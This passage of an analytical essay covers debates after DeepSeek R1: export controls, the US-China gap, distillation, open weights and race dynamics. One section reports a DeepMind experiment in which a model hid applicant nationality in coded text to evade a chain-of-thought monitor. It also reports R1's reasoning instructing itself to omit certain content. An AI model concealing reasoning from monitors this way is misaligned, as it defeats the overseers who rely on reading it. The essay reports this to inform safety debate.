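7. If there is one, America and its allies will be ahead for at least a while. Because AI systems can help to build smarter AI systems, they may be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

The smuggling step is well supported by Amodei's own figures. He values DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so a million would cost $20 billion. DeepSeek's stock therefore says little about whether China could smuggle in millions. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei added a reason for wanting a lead. If America were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that time making its systems safe. (Some people who worry about AI risk still found the essay alarming.)

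Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates a rebuttal by a Chinese AI engineer that circulated widely in China. The engineer agrees with Amodei that DeepSeek's success was a predictable result of falling costs and good engineering, and accepts that export controls make high-end chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs. But the engineer argues that AI resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons. It spreads through published papers, shared code and capital markets, and China is developing its own hardware. The engineer concludes that export controls can change the pace of progress but cannot keep China out.

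Amodei could accept most of this. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up on chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thought that would be too late to matter. His case requires controls to work only for a few years around 2027, whereas the engineer's assumes those years won't be decisive. If AI is like electricity, a country that gets it two years late loses some growth and then catches up. But if AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a country two years behind might never catch up.

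Amodei's case for calling the controls "existentially important" depends mostly on the claim that a short lead can become a lasting one, which he makes in one hedged sentence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea and the belief that very powerful AI would arrive soon and suddenly became popular among US policymakers after ChatGPT came out. Without that claim, there is still a case for controls, since a year or two of better AI could matter a lot in a war. But it is a more ordinary case, which policymakers would have to weigh against the cost to American chip companies and the encouragement to Huawei.

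The argument also depends on the leader keeping its models secure. Chip controls do not stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, though a country with few chips could run only a limited number of copies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that the choice between one AI power and two leaves out other possibilities. Mowshowitz thought that several companies might share the lead and that it was not obvious their governments would control them.

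### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought China had "roughly caught up". Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek was a fast follower, good at the easier task of repeating what a leader has shown to be possible. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older.

These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different models. Amodei's estimate compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he says was still well ahead on many tests, so if anything the true lag was longer. But R1 came out only about four months after OpenAI's first o1 models. Amodei attributes this shorter gap to reasoning models being new. Companies were still spending so little on reinforcement learning that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected the leaders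 to pull away again once they were spending hundreds of millions.

Release dates also make the gap look shorter than it was. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model than R1. DeepSeek had nearly caught up with the models American companies were selling, but not with their best unreleased ones.

Hendrycks's explanation of R1, as Mowshowitz reports it, is close to Mowshowitz's own. Once V3 was good enough and o1 had demonstrated the approach, repeating o1's result was not the hard part or very expensive. On a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks said that "we can't assume that one will have a substantial lead over the other", so a plan to race ahead of China was less reliable than it had seemed. This holds even if China had not caught up, because a seven-month lag, if it lasted, would be too short for Amodei's plan to spend six months on safety and still be comfortably ahead.

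### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would break OpenAI's terms of use. Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence", and Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said DeepSeek had stolen American technology. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, reported that R1 made the same mistakes as o1.

Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms of use but doubted that this explained R1. DeepSeek had published its training method, the most impressive part of its work was V3, and models trained in similar ways will make similar mistakes. OpenAI had also kept o1's chain of thought private, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied the reasoning that made o1 special. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

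The evidence since then supports both parts of Mowshowitz's view. The OpenAI-written answers that DeepSeek later acknowledged in V3's training data could have helped V3, but they are only weak evidence that DeepSeek built R1 by copying o1. The best evidence of deliberate distillation concerns later conduct and Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 of those conversations, less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

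A Chinese lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs doubted that copyright law would help an American company if the copier used only a model's outputs, not its weights or code. Chip controls do not help much either, since collecting another model's answers takes few chips. Distillation lets a follower shorten its lag cheaply, but only after someone else has built a better model.

### The rules since January 2025

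Mowshowitz was sure that Trump would not respond to R1 by letting China buy American chips, and for a few months he was right. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. In July it changed course, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China. Officials argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, a decision that Mowshowitz discussed on The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*.

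In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip. According to IBTimes UK, the approval that followed in January 2026 required an outside laboratory to test the chips and limited China to half as many as Nvidia sold to American customers. That limit rises with American sales. Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. By his argument it was a serious mistake, because it let China legally buy chips in bulk during the years he considered decisive.

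In November 2026, however, the administration tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been able to avoid them by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government fears that buyers will pass chips on, although it exempts many American-owned buyers.

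Amodei had considered remote access to chips less urgent than chip sales, because America can cut off a rented chip at any time. But he told ChinaTalk that the government would eventually have to stop remote access, at least on a large scale, because a company that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei, and the gap in late 2026

Chips are still DeepSeek's main problem. Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips by 2028 or even 2027. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

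Training is harder. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend chips in June to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a finished base model. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

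If that works, it will weaken Amodei's claim that China cannot make good enough chips in time, though he could still question how many Huawei can produce. It will also support Nvidia's argument that the controls create customers for Huawei. But Beijing was pushing companies towards Chinese chips even when America was willing to sell, so the controls are only part of the reason for the move.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI depend heavily on what people measure. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded in 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports. That conclusion draws on research and citations as well as the performance of models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that America had ten times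 as much computing power as China, worth one to two years. Amodei's guess that better methods cut the cost of a given model fourfold a year leads to a similar figure. If a company has a tenth of the computing power, it has to wait *t* years for better methods to make up the difference, where

4^*t* = 10, so *t* ≈ 1.7 years.

Chinese models have not been that far behind, probably because following is easier than leading. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from ChinaTalk's coverage that a company chasing the leader needs only a tenth of the computing power. If that is roughly right, it cancels out America's tenfold advantage in computing power as long as China is following, but it would not help China take the lead.

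DeepSeek's recent models fit this pattern. Willison described V4 as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". A later version of the smaller V4 Flash costs a quarter as much as R1 did for input and an eighth as much for output. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it hoped democracies could "secure a commanding lead by 2028", which implies that they did not yet have the lead Amodei had hoped to see in 2026 or 2027.

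## What did people worried about AI risk conclude?

Few people who worried about AI risk thought R1 itself was very dangerous. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model raised the chance of a catastrophe, mostly through misuse, but that society would probably cope. He worried more about DeepSeek's plan to build AGI and give it away.

### "v3 implies r1"

Mowshowitz asked Claude how much DeepSeek had spent on computing to turn V3 into R1, and got an estimate of $2 million to $3 million. Doing the same to a model like Claude Sonnet might cost $4 million to $6 million, or perhaps twice that. Many companies can afford that much. His conclusion, which he called "v3 implies r1", was that a base model can be turned into a reasoning model quickly and cheaply, so anyone who publishes the base model's weights has in effect published the reasoning model too.

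DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, between a seventh and a tenth of Claude's estimate. Distillation can cost even less. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to turn other models into reasoners, but *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* mentions a test by the computer scientist Alex Dimakis in which 17,000 were enough for a model to beat o1-preview.

To check a base model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, a company has to train a reasoning version and test that too. Testing only the base model can miss the effect of the extra training, which mostly improves a model's ability to work through a problem. R1 solved about twice as many AIME problems as V3 but knew only slightly more obscure facts.

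The step is cheap only if the base model is good. *Panic at the App Store* quotes the researcher Dibya Ghosh, who spent six months on a similar method two years earlier and found that the models of the time were not ready for it. Building a good base model is still hard. The writer Patrick McKenzie suggested that if it took only 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could draw up a plan. Mowshowitz replied that at least 9,900 of them shouldn't try, since some teams had spent far more than DeepSeek and achieved far less. If he is right, the decisions of the few organisations that can build a strong base model matter most.

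Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more interested in the 800,000 examples. In *Import AI 397*, he argued that anyone who wants to control AI has to protect chips and electricity, and also the chains of thought that strong reasoning models write, because other developers can train on them. OpenAI had hidden o1's, but anyone could now download R1 and generate as many as they liked. Clark thought this made such controls "moot" and that AI capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward".

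The ratchet is real, since nobody can take R1 back, but "moot" goes too far. Training on R1's outputs can bring another model roughly to R1's level, so a company with a better model still has something worth hiding. If R1 had supplied all the training material developers needed, Chinese companies would have had little reason to collect millions of Claude's answers through fake accounts, as Anthropic accused them of doing in 2026.

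Some people also thought that R1 had ruined the idea of regulating models by the computing used to train them. Mowshowitz disagreed, because DeepSeek's methods would produce a better model with more computing, and the largest training runs should still produce the most capable models. But as training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold can become more dangerous. If the computing needed for a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a model that only just reaches the threshold today could be matched next year by one trained with a quarter of the computing, which regulators would miss.

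### The dispute over open weights

Mowshowitz argued against open weights because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and people who have the weights can remove the safety training. In practice, the company has released a model that will do whatever its user wants. Some users will want to use it for fraud, cyberattacks or terrorism, and some will tell it to improve itself or take over the world, even if only for fun. In January 2025 he thought the only known defence was that models, including R1, were not yet capable enough to do the worst of this.

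His second argument doesn't assume that anyone means harm. If everyone has a very capable AI that obeys them, a company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval will tend to beat one that doesn't, so the other company has to follow. Each decision makes sense for the company that makes it, but together they leave people with little control over the economy. A government could order a handful of companies with closed models to stop, but it couldn't do that with millions of people who have their own copies.

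Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagreed. He said he understood the concern and acknowledged that AIs were now teaching themselves to reason, but he thought there was "no stopping this train". He thought this made openness more important, because the world needed more AIs, "not an unaccountable board ruling all of us". He also pointed out that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and that six years later everyone could download something dramatically better. Thompson suspected that AI companies called for regulation partly because it would hold back their competitors. Others welcomed the release. *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, a letter from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, describes its writer as "thrilled" by it.

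Thompson fears that the wrong people will have power over AI, while Mowshowitz fears that nobody will. Spreading more AIs among more people might help with Thompson's problem, but it makes Mowshowitz's worse. Mowshowitz argues that if nobody can steer events, power goes to whoever is most capable. People are the most capable today, so spreading power out is good for them, but once AIs are more capable, it will be good for the AIs instead.

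The GPT-2 example proves little. OpenAI had said that other researchers could reproduce its results and that it wanted to give people more time to discuss the risks, so the later spread of better models does not show that the delay was useless. GPT-2 was also far too weak to show what happens when someone releases a dangerous model. Thompson's view would be more convincing if AIs reliably served their owners, because owners could then use their AIs to keep one another in check. He would still need to answer the argument about competition, which already assumes that AIs are obedient.

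Roon thought both sides overrated open weights because running a model takes chips, so free weights mostly give power to whoever has the most chips. Mowshowitz agreed that computing power matters but didn't think access to the best models was a side issue. How much each matters depends on the danger, since one copy of a model may be enough for someone who wants help with a single attack, while dominating an industry takes a great many.

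Mowshowitz also acknowledged that governments could restrict a model after its release, because most individuals, companies and cloud providers would stop hosting it if that became illegal. He did not want to ban R1, and he said a ban would never stop determined people or an AI capable enough to ignore the law.

Thompson was still arguing for openness in July 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quotes him as saying that US companies have become "dependent on China for their defenses" because of limits on the cybersecurity work that leading American models will do. He wanted the government to loosen those limits and put American makers of open models on an equal footing with Chinese ones. This is a better argument than the one about GPT-2. When an American model refuses to help, an attacker can switch to an open Chinese model, and a defender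 who is not allowed to do the same is worse off. But the argument works only because the Chinese models can't be recalled, which was Mowshowitz's original complaint.

### Two opposite mistakes

Mowshowitz feared that Washington would make one or both of two mistakes. The first was a panic like the one over the "missile gap" in the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. He worried that a similar false belief about China's lead would start a rush to AGI, in which officials treated safety work as a delay and even pressed companies to give it up. The second was surrender. America might drop the export controls he considered its best advantage over China, or publish its strongest models with no idea how people would stay in control of them.

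There were early signs of the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and said his company would "pull up some releases", which Mowshowitz took to mean going faster with fewer precautions.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble" in posts that "AI #101" quotes. He said that no lab has a solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that even a lab that wants to be careful has to worry that others will cut corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up. Adler had left OpenAI in mid-November 2024, two months before R1 came out, so he was not reacting to it, though he announced his departure only after the release. Mowshowitz thought his words applied "that much more now". That seems fair, because the pressure to speed up grows as rivals get closer, and R1 convinced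 many Americans that a rival was closer than they had thought.

The first International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out the same week and was not a response to R1 either. The 298-page report had the backing of 30 countries, the OECD, the UN and the EU, so most of the work must have predated January. Mowshowitz read only the executive summary. He thought it was written too timidly to spell out its own alarming implications, but he liked its emphasis on the future of AI as something people choose.

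### Amodei's essay and the case for talks

Amodei's essay on export controls disappointed Mowshowitz more than any other call to race, because Amodei heads Anthropic, a company founded with safety in mind. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, counted 24 uses of "control" in it, all about exports. The words "safe", "safety" and "alignment" did not appear. Mowshowitz called the essay's rhetoric "rather alarming and deeply disappointing", though he said it did not go much further than Amodei's earlier writing. He also praised Anthropic's safety culture and its apparent decision not to release a reasoning model.

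A word count cannot show what Amodei believes, and he did tell ChinaTalk that a lead would give America time to make its systems safe. But omitting that reason from the essay changes its advice. Someone who read only the essay would find a case for America to get ahead and use AI to build better AI, but no reason for it ever to slow down.

Mowshowitz supported the same export controls but opposed a race. These positions are consistent because the controls slow the follower without requiring the leader to speed up. A longer lead also makes it easier for the leader to be cautious. A three-month American pause would use up half of a six-month lead over China, but only a sixth of an 18-month lead.

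But nothing makes the leader use that time for caution. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also race each other, and export controls do not affect that. Mowshowitz therefore needs a second policy to restrain American companies, but in January 2025 the federal government was loosening its restraints on them. According to several of Mowshowitz's sources, when Trump cancelled Biden's executive order, he ended the requirement that companies report on their training of large models.

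The controls also complicate the talks with China that Mowshowitz wanted. China would like more chips, so America could offer to relax the controls. But if American companies say openly that the aim is a permanent advantage, China has good reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together.

Mowshowitz opposed racing, but *Panic at the App Store* allows that it might be reasonable if DeepSeek had a clear path to AGI and intended to publish it, Beijing would not stop it, and no deal was possible. He did not think things had reached that point. Instead, he wanted to prepare for cooperation with China, get more information about what the large American labs were training, and put more work into alignment, including methods that might survive open release. He also wanted America to let in more skilled immigrants, including DeepSeek's engineers. This was nearly the same plan he had before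 R1, which he admitted "should make you suspicious". He also did not think talks with China were very likely.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, called DeepSeek a wake-up call and wanted an international ban on further development towards AGI. Mowshowitz thought this position followed from Leahy's belief that building AGI soon will go wrong. R1 made a ban look more urgent but also harder to enforce. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster that was small by the standards of the big American companies, and turning V3 into R1 took so little computing that inspectors could easily miss it. A ban would therefore have to apply to base models.

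The economist Robin Hanson thought R1 was good news for people worried about AI. If rivals can quickly copy each advance, nobody gets far ahead, and companies have less reason to pay for research. For example, a $1 billion project that earns $200 million a month until someone copies it would bring in $2.4 billion with a year's head start. With only four months, it would bring in $800 million, so a sensible company would not start it.

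Investment has not slowed so far, as Nvidia's sales show, although it might have grown faster without the copying. When nobody gets far ahead, it is harder for one company to dominate, but the leader also has less time to be careful, so whether this is good depends on which risk you fear more.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

R1's training method was another worry. Safety teams read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful, which works only while the model thinks in language people can follow. R1-Zero was not rewarded for readability, and its reasoning mixed English and Chinese. TIME's *DeepSeek's Hidden AI Safety Warning* reports that researchers feared future models would become more capable by abandoning human language altogether, though they did not find the switching alarming in itself.

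DeepSeek gave up only a little performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, but companies in a close race might refuse to give up more.

Readable reasoning can also be misleading. "AI #101" describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model approved or rejected loans. The model could see each applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the outcome. It was not supposed to use this information, and a monitor checked its chain of thought for signs that it had. The model learned to hide the nationality in its text in coded form and used it anyway. DeepMind solved this by rewarding steps that an overseer approved of, regardless of their results. This stopped the cheating, but Mowshowitz thought it would usually reduce performance too much.

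If developers leave the chain of thought alone, it may become unreadable, but if they punish a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide things. DeepSeek's compromise was reasonable because it rewarded R1 for its choice of language and mostly left the content of the reasoning alone.

Because DeepSeek had not hidden R1's chain of thought, researchers could also use it to find problems with the model. The Center for AI Policy's *A 'Wake-up Call' for AI* describes tests in which R1's reasoning included instructions to itself not to mention misconduct by the Chinese government. The group saw this as a reason to require more transparency, since a model's answers can leave out what its reasoning contains. The finding also casts doubt on Mowshowitz's statement that R1 gave balanced answers on such subjects when people ran it themselves, and that the censorship was only on DeepSeek's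 website.

### DeepSeek's own safety work

When R1 came out, DeepSeek did not seem to have thought much about the risks of AGI, and Mowshowitz summed up its safety plan as "Yolo". Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether the company had any safety researchers. Another commentator had met a former DeepSeek intern who needed the term "AI doomer" explained.

Two days later, Mowshowitz reported that DeepSeek had signed a set of safety commitments from CAICT, a research institute backed by the Chinese government. According to the social media post he quotes, companies that sign agree to set up a safety governance structure, test their models, study the most serious risks, including loss of control, and publish the results. The commitments are not legally binding. He thought this was far from enough, but "a very good sign" that agreements with China were possible.

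DeepSeek has published some safety results since then. The revised R1 paper of September 2025 rates the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher when combined with the filters on DeepSeek's service. People who run R1 themselves do not get those filters. The paper also says that further training of a public model can undo its protections, as Mowshowitz had said about open weights.

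An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic et al., 2026), was more critical. It found "strong safety vulnerabilities" in R1 compared with V3, and warned that R1 could also be used to undermine the safeguards of other models. This adds to the problem with "v3 implies r1", because a company that publishes a fairly safe base model may be making it easy for others to build a more capable and less safe one.

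At least one senior person at DeepSeek has become openly worried. Gizmodo's *'I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.'* quotes a company representative saying that technology companies needed to act as "defender". McAleer had suggested a framework for managing the risks as DeepSeek scaled up its reasoning models, and a safety section in a paper and a worried speech fall some way short of that.

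### Would Beijing keep allowing open releases?

Mowshowitz doubted that the Chinese government would let DeepSeek keep publishing its weights as its models improved. Beijing wants to control what people can read, and DeepSeek can filter answers on its own website but not on other people's computers. He thought officials had not understood V3 and R1 until it was too late to stop them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, expected China to have to choose between censorship and its AI industry in ten years, but Mowshowitz thought it would have to choose within two.

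He also doubted whether DeepSeek would stay open. Liang had said that the company would not become closed, because having a strong technical ecosystem "first" was more important. Mowshowitz took "first" to mean that DeepSeek might change its mind once it had that ecosystem. When he asked R1 to translate the original Chinese, its translation suggested a longer-term commitment.

Nearly two years later, neither doubt has come true. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 in 2026, although V4 was much more capable than R1 and close to the best American models. Beijing has tightened its rules on AI in other ways. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers,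 and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

Beijing seems to have decided that open models are worth encouraging, at least for now. The government can still refuse a licence, however simple the application, so the rules could let it stop a release it considered too dangerous. Mowshowitz ultimately doubted that Beijing would let DeepSeek release AGI openly, and DeepSeek has not yet asked for permission to do so.
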